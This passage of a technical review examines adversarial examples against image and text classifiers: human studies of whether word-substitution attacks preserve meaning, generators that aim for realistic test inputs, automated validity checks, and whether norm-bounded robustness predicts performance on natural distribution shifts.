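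Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, in three experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose which was more like, for example, a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph did not show the class they were asked about, so neither picture was an obvious choice. People's choices matched the networks' slightly more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and the effect grew with the size of the change.

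People can be influenced by differences that they would dismiss as noise, which complicates the idea of an imperceptible change. But this doesn't cast doubt on the labels, because someone who thinks one picture of an omelette is slightly more cat-like than another still knows that both show an omelette.

The answers on offer can also make people and machines appear to agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate the wrong labels that networks give to a wide range of adversarial images, many of them made without a norm limit. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement dropped to near chance when they controlled for the selection of images and the answers on offer. People had partly been making educated guesses from superficial features such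 as colour. The inverted patterns and paired photographs guard against some of this guessing, but a forced choice between two classes is still little evidence of what people would call a picture if they could answer freely.

### Meaning after word substitution

For text, the main evidence concerns attacks that replace words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks that are supposed to preserve meaning. TextFooler swaps influential words for similar ones, and the Genetic attack repeatedly selects and combines altered texts. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers collected ten judgements from Mechanical Turk workers on each of 100 altered texts that had fooled the model.

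The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack 2.70 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had proposed 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a successful attack. Workers often disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten gave the most common answer.

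One of TextFooler's examples shows why the scores were low. It changed a reviewer's praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each replacement is somewhat related to the original word, but the phrase is no longer a compliment. The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a human reader might reasonably do the same.

Workers could also often tell that the texts had been altered. In a separate test on short film reviews, they judged whether each text was real or altered by a computer, and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals as altered. For 50% of TextFooler's texts, an automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Some of the errors were of types that are rare in human writing, such as "a"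 before a plural word ("a grates, lanky flick"), which the checker found 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's filters stricter. They asked people which word swaps and sentence changes preserved meaning, raised the minimum similarity scores accordingly, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. The researchers did not collect meaning ratings for the two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

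| Dataset | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The stricter limits lowered the attack's success rate by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. When the researchers removed only that limit, the attack succeeded on 53–87% of texts, whereas removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points. Workers also found the stricter attack's texts harder to identify and were right 58.8% of the time.

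A strict filter also blocks replacements that readers would have accepted, and this must account for some of the lost successes, so we cannot conclude that more than 70% of the original successes had changed the meaning. Preserving meaning is also a stricter standard than preserving the label, because a review's meaning can change considerably while the review stays favourable. The results do show that the reported weakness of these models depended heavily on settings that nobody had properly checked with readers.

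### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people to judge altered texts, 200 of them through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and the rest through advertisements and university networks. The researchers used nine word-substitution attacks to alter film and business reviews, and the altered texts were at most 50 words long. Each participant read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. They labeled each text's sentiment as positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

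Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Readers disagreed with the dataset's label in about 28% of judgements on the altered texts, but also in about 11% of those on the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points.

The averages hide large differences between attacks:

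| Attack | How it works | Correct label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERTAttack | Language model proposes words | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
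| PWWS | Replaces one word at a time | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | Replaces one word at a time | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Replaces one word at a time | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| None (originals) | – | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Readers guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 55.4% means that they could barely identify the original sentiment after BAE and CLARE had altered the text. Readers' accuracy on four other attacks (FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler) did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals. Small differences in the table mean little because each attack received only about 210 judgements, for a margin of error of about seven points either way.

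BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than most of the other attacks even though they were the worst at preserving labels, probably because their replacement words come from a language model and so fit the sentence even when they reverse its opinion. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had pointed out the same problem with fluency measures. The Genetic attack, the first version of FGA's method, did worst in the meaning ratings by Morris and colleagues, but FGA did well here on both label and suspicion. A ranking on one dataset and question may therefore not hold on another.

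### The number of changed words

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether the size of the change affected readers' judgments. They chose texts with up to 40% of the words replaced, spread evenly over that range. The more words an attack had replaced, the more often readers suspected a computer and the less clear they found the meaning. But the researchers found no correlation between the number of replaced words and how often readers gave the correct label.

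The result makes sense because one swap can reverse the opinion in a short review that would survive ten harmless swaps. Suspicion still rises with each additional replacement because the reader has another chance to notice something odd.

In these texts, the number of edits was related to how natural the text seemed but not to whether it kept its label. A tighter distance limit would have made the texts look less suspicious without making their labels more likely to be correct. This is a problem for testers who rely on such a limit to justify copying the seed's label.

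The test looked only for a straight-line relationship, so not finding one does not prove that the number of words changed never matters. Every text had already fooled a classifier and passed through an attack's own filters, so the sample is weak evidence about arbitrary edits. The mix of attacks also varied with the size of the change, because FGA and IGA never replace more than 20% of the words. All the texts were short reviews.

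### People as attackers

People might write better than attack programs under the same restrictions. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to fool a film-review classifier by replacing individual words while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers could not add or delete words. They saw the classifier's new answer after every attempt, and colours showed which words influenced it most. The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment and naturalness of every version.

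The table gives the share of reviews on which each attacker fooled the classifier and the share of those successes that kept the review's original sentiment. For the successes that kept it, the last column gives the average loss of naturalness on a five-point scale.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment | Loss of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
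| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |

People fooled the classifier about half the time, but often by changing the review's sentiment. Only about 28% of their reviews both fooled it and kept the sentiment, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. People needed an average of 11 attempts per success, while TextFooler needed 515.

Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between human and machine edits in most comparisons, but this does not show that the two are equally natural. At most about 48 human-written texts qualified for the comparison, and the intervals around the estimates are wide. The data are compatible with a moderate advantage for either people or TextFooler.

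The workers' difficulties suggest that the restriction itself is part of the problem. They succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote a misleading review from scratch in a warm-up task, and 86% of the time when they could replace words without preserving the meaning. People normally rephrase a sentence to express the same opinion differently, and a rule that allows only single-word swaps excludes most ways to do that. The researchers suggest that future work look at phrases instead.

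Texts with a larger share of words replaced also tended to be rated less natural, but the correlation was −0.31, so the share of words replaced accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Which words an attacker changes, and how well the new ones fit, probably matters more.

Attacks seem less likely to change the correct label of a long text, since one word seldom decides the sentiment of a long review. BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of the film reviews studied by Mozes and colleagues, which were mostly much longer than 50 words. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of BAE's short texts. The figures for the particle-swarm attack (PSO or SememePSO) were 82% and 63.5%. Method may explain part of the difference, because Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text and left out texts with an exactly neutral average.

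### What readers were asked

Small differences in how the question is worded can change the result. Morris and colleagues warn against asking people how "similar" two texts are. Readers tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so the question partly measures edit distance again. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning is better, although highlighting the changes may make readers stricter.

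Two surprising results in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues may also come from the wording of a question. They report that readers were more likely to see grammatical errors in texts they believed were written by humans, and that readers reported fewer errors as more words were replaced. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers treated "yes" as a report of errors, correcting this would reverse both results, and grammatical mistakes would make readers more suspicious, as one would expect. The figures for labels and suspicion come from other questions and would not change.

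Suspicion is also only a rough measure of naturalness. Readers who are told that some texts are altered will look for faults, and those in the survey suspected about a fifth of the genuine texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that many of these attacks would fail wherever people check the text, but that depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 incoming texts are altered and that readers flag texts at the rates in the survey. They would catch about 60 of the altered texts but also flag about 2,120 genuine ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged texts would be altered, so a moderator could hardly reject them all.

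A text that seems human-written may not be naturalistic, because it can still be unlike anything a system's users send. Real messages can also look altered if they were written in a hurry and are full of typing errors. The samples are also narrow. The surveys of text concentrated on English reviews, and Morris and colleagues measured suspicion only on texts averaging 20 words because longer ones take readers too long to check.

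Human ratings are better for finding bad labels than for proving that every label in a norm ball is good. A few hundred readers can show that an attack often reverses the sentiment of a review. But ratings of some pictures in a ball don't establish the labels of the rest, because a search guided by another model may find pictures that look quite different from those rated. People can still label the apparent failures before a tester counts them. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, each person labeled 2,629 altered pictures, in batches of 100 over several days.

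## Experiments with generators that aim for realistic inputs

A tester who wants realistic inputs could drop the limit on pixel changes and search only among inputs that resemble real data. Researchers have tried this with generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images or sentences, and with structured descriptions, such as the strokes that make up a digit. Each test still needs a correct label, and a label copied from the seed is more likely to be wrong after a large change.

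### Searching a latent space

Many generative models turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Similar vectors usually produce similar images, so a search can change the vector and use the model to generate each new image. If the model is good, all of these images lie on or near the data manifold, whereas most direct changes to pixels lead away from it.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained two networks on 60,000 handwritten digits. The generator, G, turns 64 numbers into a picture, and the inverter, I, estimates which numbers would produce a given picture. For a seed x and a classifier f, the search looks for

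$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

and the test picture is G(z*). The simpler version of the search has four steps.

1. Convert the seed to a latent vector with the inverter.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors within a short distance of it and turn each into a picture.
3. Run the classifier on the pictures. If its answer never changes, widen the range by 0.01 and draw again.
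4. Once some pictures change the answer, keep the one whose vector is closest to the seed's.

This is a minimum-norm attack that measures distance between latent vectors instead of between pictures. It needs only the classifier's predictions, and with a text generator it also works on sentences. In one example, the task was to classify how a sentence relates to the statement that a man in shorts is grilling. "The man is walking his dog" contradicts that statement. The search changed it to "The man is walking by the dog", which is fluent and still a contradiction, but a simple classifier labelled it as following from the statement. Fooling the most accurate of three classifiers took a much larger change, to "A man is winning a race".

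Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study with 20 seed digits and 13 responses to each question. Respondents said the altered digit looked handwritten 88% of the time when it had fooled a random forest that was 90% accurate, and 71% of the time when it had fooled LeNet, a neural network that was 99% accurate. They also preferred these changes to those made by the gradient sign method 78% of the time, although that method's pictures depend heavily on the choice of ε.

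Zhao and colleagues did not ask people which digit they saw. They acknowledge that they assume small changes to the latent vector preserve the class. With photographs of churches and towers, the search sometimes fooled the classifier by turning a tree into a tower, so "tower" was not obviously the wrong answer.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The tool makes a population of vectors by adding random noise to the seed's vector, then decodes them and runs the classifier on the resulting pictures. It rejects any picture that gets the same answer as the seed and ranks the rest by how close their vectors are to the seed's. It then combines and slightly alters the closest vectors to make the next generation. Kang and colleagues wanted pictures near the boundary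 between two classes. They expected some to be unclear even to people, and one of their examples could be a 4 or a 9.

This problem should get worse as classifiers get better. If a classifier correctly labels nearly every realistic digit, and a search moves from a 4 through other realistic digits, the classifier's answer will first change close to where people also start to see a 9. A pixel search usually finds an error much sooner, among images unlike any in the training data. Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because their search had to move an average of 1.61 in latent space to fool LeNet but only 1.24 to fool the random forest.

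### Editing a structured description

A tester can also generate inputs without a neural generator. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, which represents a digit as a set of smooth curves, each defined by a few points.

1. Trace the seed to get its curves, make two copies, and move one randomly chosen point in one copy.
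2. Redraw both copies as ordinary pictures and run the classifier on them.
3. For each picture, subtract the highest confidence in any wrong digit from the confidence in the correct one, then multiply the two results. A negative product means that the classifier got one picture right and the other wrong.
4. Favour pairs that are close to this condition, whose two pictures are alike, and that differ from the pairs already found. Move another point and repeat, for 4,000 generations.

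The curves keep the strokes smooth, so the result looks drawn instead of speckled. Twenty people judged 180 of the misclassified digits, one person per picture. A classifier with 99.11% accuracy had misclassified 90 of these. People recognised 69 of those 90 as the seed's digit, and the rest, nearly a quarter, looked like a different digit or were unreadable.

DeepJanus also generates roads for a simulated self-driving car by moving points along the road's centre line until the car leaves its lane. American design guidelines provide an outside standard for the realism of these roads, recommending a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. A well-trained driving system failed almost only on roads that violated good engineering practice, while many of the roads on which a poorly trained one failed were acceptable. Riccio and Tonella consider this result useful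 in itself, because they count a system as passing the test if it fails only on roads nobody would build.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers this process towards a picture that a classifier mislabels. The tester chooses the true label, which the picture should show, and the wrong label the classifier should give it. Each step then has up to three parts.

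1. The diffusion model removes some noise, guided by the true label, which gives a cleaner picture x̄.
2. The program moves x̄ in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label:

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \sigma^2 s\,\nabla_{\bar{x}} \log p_f(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid \bar{x})$$

Here σ is the noise level at that step and s sets the strength of the push, 0.3 in the experiments.

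3. If the tester has supplied a reference photograph, the program blends it into the areas that matter most for recognising the true class.

After the last step, the program adjusts the starting noise in the same direction and begins again, for three rounds in total. It keeps the pictures that the classifier mislabels.

The method does not need a seed, because the label comes from the instruction given to the diffusion model. But if the program pushes the model towards a different class from the one it was instructed to generate, the result may be something in between, so a person still has to check it.

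ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 97.6% of the time when it could use the classifier's gradients. Huang and Tang call the pictures natural based on four automated scores. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is essentially the L2 distance on a logarithmic scale, although they criticise norms for matching human perception poorly. ScoreAdv's ratio of 30.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 7/255 per colour value, and PGD's ratio of 23.9 to about 16/255. The usual ImageNet limit is 4/255, so the comparison provides little information about PGD as testers normally use it.

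### Five generators and 220 judges

The best direct comparison is the 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella, who tested five generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), street photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Two of the generators change pixels directly. DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepXplore changes the brightness, adds a patch of random pixels or brightens random squares. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models, and the fifth generator is DeepJanus.

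Each tool produced 100 misclassified digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, all from seeds showing a 5. Each tool except DeepJanus, which had no suitable description for photographs, also produced 20 misclassified pictures from the class "pizza". The 220 participants chose a label for each picture or said that it did not belong to the domain. Two people judged each picture, and Riccio and Tonella discarded any picture on which the two disagreed. In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining pictures that people judged to belong to the domain, and "label kept" is the share of valid pictures that still showed the seed's class.

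| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

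Sinvad generated 100 pictures of house numbers from seeds that showed a 5. People agreed on 74 of them and found 67 of those valid (90%), but only about 6 of the valid ones (9%) still showed a 5. The other 61 or so looked like house numbers, but a test that copied the seed's label would have counted every one as an error, even where the classifier agreed with people. DLFuzz did far better on handwritten digits, where 100% of its pictures were valid and 99% kept their label.

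The contrast is partly due to the choice of dataset. On house numbers, only half of DLFuzz's pictures kept their labels, and DeepJanus, which changes strokes, preserved as few labels as Sinvad. The house-number pictures are small and blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. Apart from one easy attention check, each survey contained only generated pictures, so the study doesn't show how often people would have misread the originals. The figures also look cleaner than they are because they exclude the 24–32% of each tool's house numbers on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to read.

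Multiplying the figures gives about 98 confirmed errors per 100 generated digits for DLFuzz and 56 for Sinvad. For house numbers, DLFuzz had about 35 and Sinvad about 6, while DeepXplore had the most with 41. The ImageNet percentages are based on very few pictures. People agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 pictures and rejected 4 of those, so its 83% is five out of six.

This is strong evidence that generators of realistic-looking inputs can fail to preserve labels, at least for seeds showing a 5. It is weaker evidence for distance limits, since neither pixel-changing tool firmly limits the total change, and DeepXplore turned some digits almost completely white or black. Participants also did not rate realism. DLFuzz's MNIST pictures had reliable labels but were not naturalistic, since they often have a faintly speckled background, while every original digit has a black one.

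Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad strays too far because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. This may partly explain Sinvad's unrecognisable ImageNet pictures, but Feature Perturbations still failed to preserve nearly half of its labels on digits and more than half on house numbers. A tester can avoid the generator's mistakes by selecting difficult photographs from real collections.

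### Automated validity checks

Since human judges are slow and expensive, some testers screen generated pictures with a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier. An autoencoder should rebuild familiar kinds of pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the testers reject any picture that differs too much from its rebuilt version.

The threshold between valid and invalid pictures is hard to set. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) used a second dataset of pictures that are certainly invalid. For handwritten digits, this was a set of clothing pictures, and the threshold was the one that best separated the two. The resulting validator rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. SelfOracle, a validator first built for self-driving cars, needs no second dataset. It fits a curve to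 the rebuilding errors on the training data, and the tester picks a threshold that would reject a chosen share of ordinary pictures. Riccio and Tonella chose one in 10,000.

Dola and colleagues ran their validator on the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic. It rejected 42% of the pictures on average and every picture from DeepConcolic. They then added the autoencoder's estimate of how probable a picture is to DeepXplore's objective, to steer the search toward familiar pictures. PGD has no such realism term. The new version produced 5.6 times as many accepted digits as the old one and 1.6 times as many accepted house numbers. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to validate the results, and no people checked the pictures.

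Riccio and Tonella checked both validators against human judgments, and the agreement averaged 78%. They call this a good match, but their counts imply that a program that accepted every picture would have averaged about 88%, because people judged most of the pictures valid.

The validators made mistakes in both directions:

- They rejected pictures that people recognised. Dola and colleagues' validator turned down 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people found valid, apparently because of the speckled backgrounds. It also rejected all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them.
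- They accepted pictures that people did not recognise. Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture, including the four from Sinvad that people had rejected. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoders had learned to rebuild almost any combination of edges and textures, whether or not it formed an object.

Dola and colleagues' validator did worst on DeepXplore's digits. It accepted all 18 that people found invalid and rejected 65 of the 75 that people found valid. It may have accepted the invalid ones because nearly blank pictures are easy to reconstruct.

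A validator compares low-level features with the training data, while people judge whether they can recognise the object. Rejecting a digit with a speckled background is reasonable when testing whether such digits occur in MNIST, so some of the disagreement comes from the difference between naturalistic and valid inputs. But a check that accepts blank digits and incoherent photographs does not reliably measure either property. It also cannot detect a changed label, since a realistic 1 made from a 5 passes easily.

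Dola and colleagues' figure of 42% invalid is therefore probably too high by human standards. They found between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits invalid on three of the four classifiers they tested, but people in the later study accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed.

### Attacks on photographs without a norm limit

Some attacks on photographs drop the norm limit and instead make changes that are supposed to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people could tell the altered photographs from real ones. They recruited 346 participants to judge six attacks, with a separate group for each. Every participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

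Participants saw one picture at a time and did not necessarily see the original of an altered picture. Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if its pictures look as real as ordinary photographs from the same collection. In this report's terms, their definition is closer to naturalistic than to imperceptible.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether real and altered photographs received similar ratings, because when an ordinary significance test finds no difference, that may only mean the study was too small. They first chose 0.2 points as the largest difference in average ratings they would treat as negligible, based on how much the ratings of real photographs had varied between groups. Then they tested two claims at the 5% level, that real photographs score more than 0.2 points above altered ones and that they score more than 0.2 points below. An attack passes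 only if the data rule out both claims.

| Attack | How it changes the photograph | Participants | Fooled the classifier | Altered, mean rating | Real, mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all the colours | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourising network | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours from real scenes | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
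| DiffAttack | Alters a diffusion model's latent vector | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Samples pictures with similar content that fool the classifier | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Moves through a diffusion model's latent space | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failure does not by itself prove that people can see a difference, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the allowed margin. The diffusion attacks did somewhat better than the colour attacks overall, although SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, beat DiffAttack. AdvPP's images looked the most realistic but seldom fooled the classifier.

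The test was demanding partly because the classifier had been adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 4/255, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. Participants had also practised spotting modified pictures and were looking for them. They did not rate pictures from any norm-bounded attack, so the results do not show whether PGD's pictures would have looked more or less real. Participants also were not asked what the pictures showed, and ACA's pictures often only vaguely resembled the original.

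The study also casts doubt on the automated scores that papers cite as evidence of naturalness. The Fréchet distance compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of a neural network's internal features, and a lower value is supposed to mean greater realism. Natural Color Fool, which people rated worst, had the best value of the six at 147, and AdvPP, which people rated best, had the worst at 1,865. One of the four scores for ScoreAdv is a version of this distance based on a different network. In Huang and Tang's comparison, Natural Color Fool had nearly the worst value. The two studies attacked different classifiers, but a measure that can rank the same attack best in one study and nearly worst in another is weak evidence that ScoreAdv's pictures are natural.

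Asking GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, was more informative but also unreliable. It recognised 96% of the real photographs and flagged about 90% or more of the pictures from four attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the set that people also found hardest.

### Trading damage against fidelity

A tester could instead start with changes that resemble ordinary faults, such as blur or typing errors, and look for the most damaging combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) did this for photographs, pairs of questions and two sets of programming tasks. Each task had four types of change with six levels each, from none to severe, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For photographs, the types were noise, glass blur, brightness and coarse pixels.

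TESTNAV applies each combination it tries to the whole test set and computes two scores, the loss of performance and the fidelity of the altered inputs to the originals. It searches for the Pareto front, the set of combinations for which no other combination is at least as good on both scores and better on one, using the same type of evolutionary algorithm as DeepJanus. TESTNAV found the whole front up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that also found all of it, though simpler searches made faster progress during the search in five of the eight comparisons.

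The search is much less intrusive than PGD because it chooses among 1,296 settings, while PGD tailors a pattern to each picture. Whether its inputs are naturalistic depends partly on what the fidelity scores measure.

| Score | Used for | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Photographs | Each altered picture with its own original |
| Kernel distance (KID) | Photographs | The collection of altered pictures with the collection of originals |
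| chrF | Text and code | The short runs of characters in the altered and original texts |
| BERT-F1 | Text and code | A language model's representations of the two texts |

Three of the four metrics measure closeness to the seed, so they have faults similar to those of norms and edit distances. For example, chrF scores a misspelling higher than a natural paraphrase. KID comes closer to measuring naturalness because it compares whole collections of images, but it uses the clean test set as the reference. If a camera will often work in poor light and the test set contains only daylight images, KID gives realistic dark images a worse fidelity score.

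The choice of score also affects which combinations of changes look best. For photographs, SSIM and KID each gave a front of 27 combinations. Under SSIM, 21 used only one or two types of change, while under KID, 16 used three or four. Arif and colleagues did not ask people which set looked more realistic. The front always includes the most damaging combination, however badly it degrades the inputs, because no other combination causes as large a loss.

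Any realism in these tests comes mainly from the list of changes, since cameras produce noise and people make typing errors. Neither score reflects how often a particular combination occurs. To predict errors in deployment, a tester would have to measure that frequency separately, from the data the system receives.

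## Whether norm-bounded robustness predicts performance on natural data

A model that withstands small pixel changes might also perform better with new cameras, bad weather or unfamiliar scenes. If so, robust accuracy would help predict performance in deployment, even though the images PGD generates never occur there. Researchers can check this by testing models of known robustness on unaltered images.

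*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for such checks. It tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. Some conditions were natural distribution shifts, which used unmodified photographs from a different source than the training data. Others were synthetic, such as added noise, blur, simulated weather and PGD attacks.

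### Separating robustness from accuracy

A better classifier usually does better on every test set, so high accuracy on new data does not by itself show that a model is robust. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%, the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data, but it has lost 14 points compared with the first model's 5.

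Taori and colleagues therefore asked how accurate a model should be on the new data, given its standard accuracy. They plotted both accuracies for 78 models trained without any special method for robustness and fitted a line, after rescaling each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)). The line gives a baseline β, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above or below it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

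If the baseline were 68% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 80% for one with 90%, the two models above would score +7 and −4 points.

A training method can raise this score and still make a model worse. If it lowers accuracy a lot on the standard test and a little on the new one, the model ends up above the line but less accurate on both. The researchers therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new data compared with the same model without that training. A useful method should improve both measures.

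### Results on natural photographs

ImageNetV2 is a test set built by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as possible. Every model did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both. Standard accuracy almost entirely predicted the size of the drop, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. The fit was nearly as good (r² = 0.95) on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Most models trained specifically for robustness were close to the same line as other models.

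Taori and colleagues also checked whether models with high effective robustness under synthetic changes had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for PGD attacks. Ordinary accuracy would have been a much better guide than robust accuracy for choosing between two of these models for use on new photographs.

The near-zero correlation is not decisive, because there was little variation to explain on ImageNetV2, where even the best models were only about two points above the line. But results on the other natural test sets led to similar conclusions, and no single synthetic measure predicted performance on all of them.

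Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. For one model trained with 300 million extra images, accuracy on ImageNetV2 dropped by 7.5 points instead of the usual 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection scored slightly lower than its standard accuracy predicted.

### Where adversarial training does help

Two of the natural tests used video. Consecutive frames look almost identical to people, but a classifier may get one right and the next wrong. Each model was scored on its worst frame among the 20 surrounding a chosen one, so these tests are the closest natural counterpart to a search in a norm ball. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Among ResNet-50 models, however, their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Their accuracy fell less between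 the chosen frame and the worst one, but ordinary models still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One PGD-trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because robust networks rely much less on fine texture than ordinary ones do, and a painting of a dog lacks the texture of real fur. The result shows that robustness in a norm ball can carry over to natural data.

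There is also a theoretical reason to expect some protection against random noise. Suppose that a picture is at L2 distance d from a flat boundary between two labels, and that a camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has, so the probability of an error is

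$$P = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

Randomised smoothing uses this formula in reverse, to calculate the distance from the probability. With σ = 0.1, the probability is 16% when the boundary is 0.1 away, 2.3% at 0.2 and less than one in a million at 0.5. This noise changes a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5 in L2, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5, so moving the boundary a little farther away protects against random changes far outside the ball.

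Real boundaries are curved, but a weaker link holds for any shape. If a model errs on a share μ of a picture's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies are within L2 distance σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that flat boundaries keep errors farthest away for a given error rate. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is only 0.23. So if most noisy copies have no error within 0.23, the model must get more than 99% of them right. This result concerns distances from noisy pictures, while testers usually measure robustness from clean ones. Taori and colleagues cite experiments by Ford and colleagues as evidence that robustness to noise and norm-bounded robustness are also related in practice.

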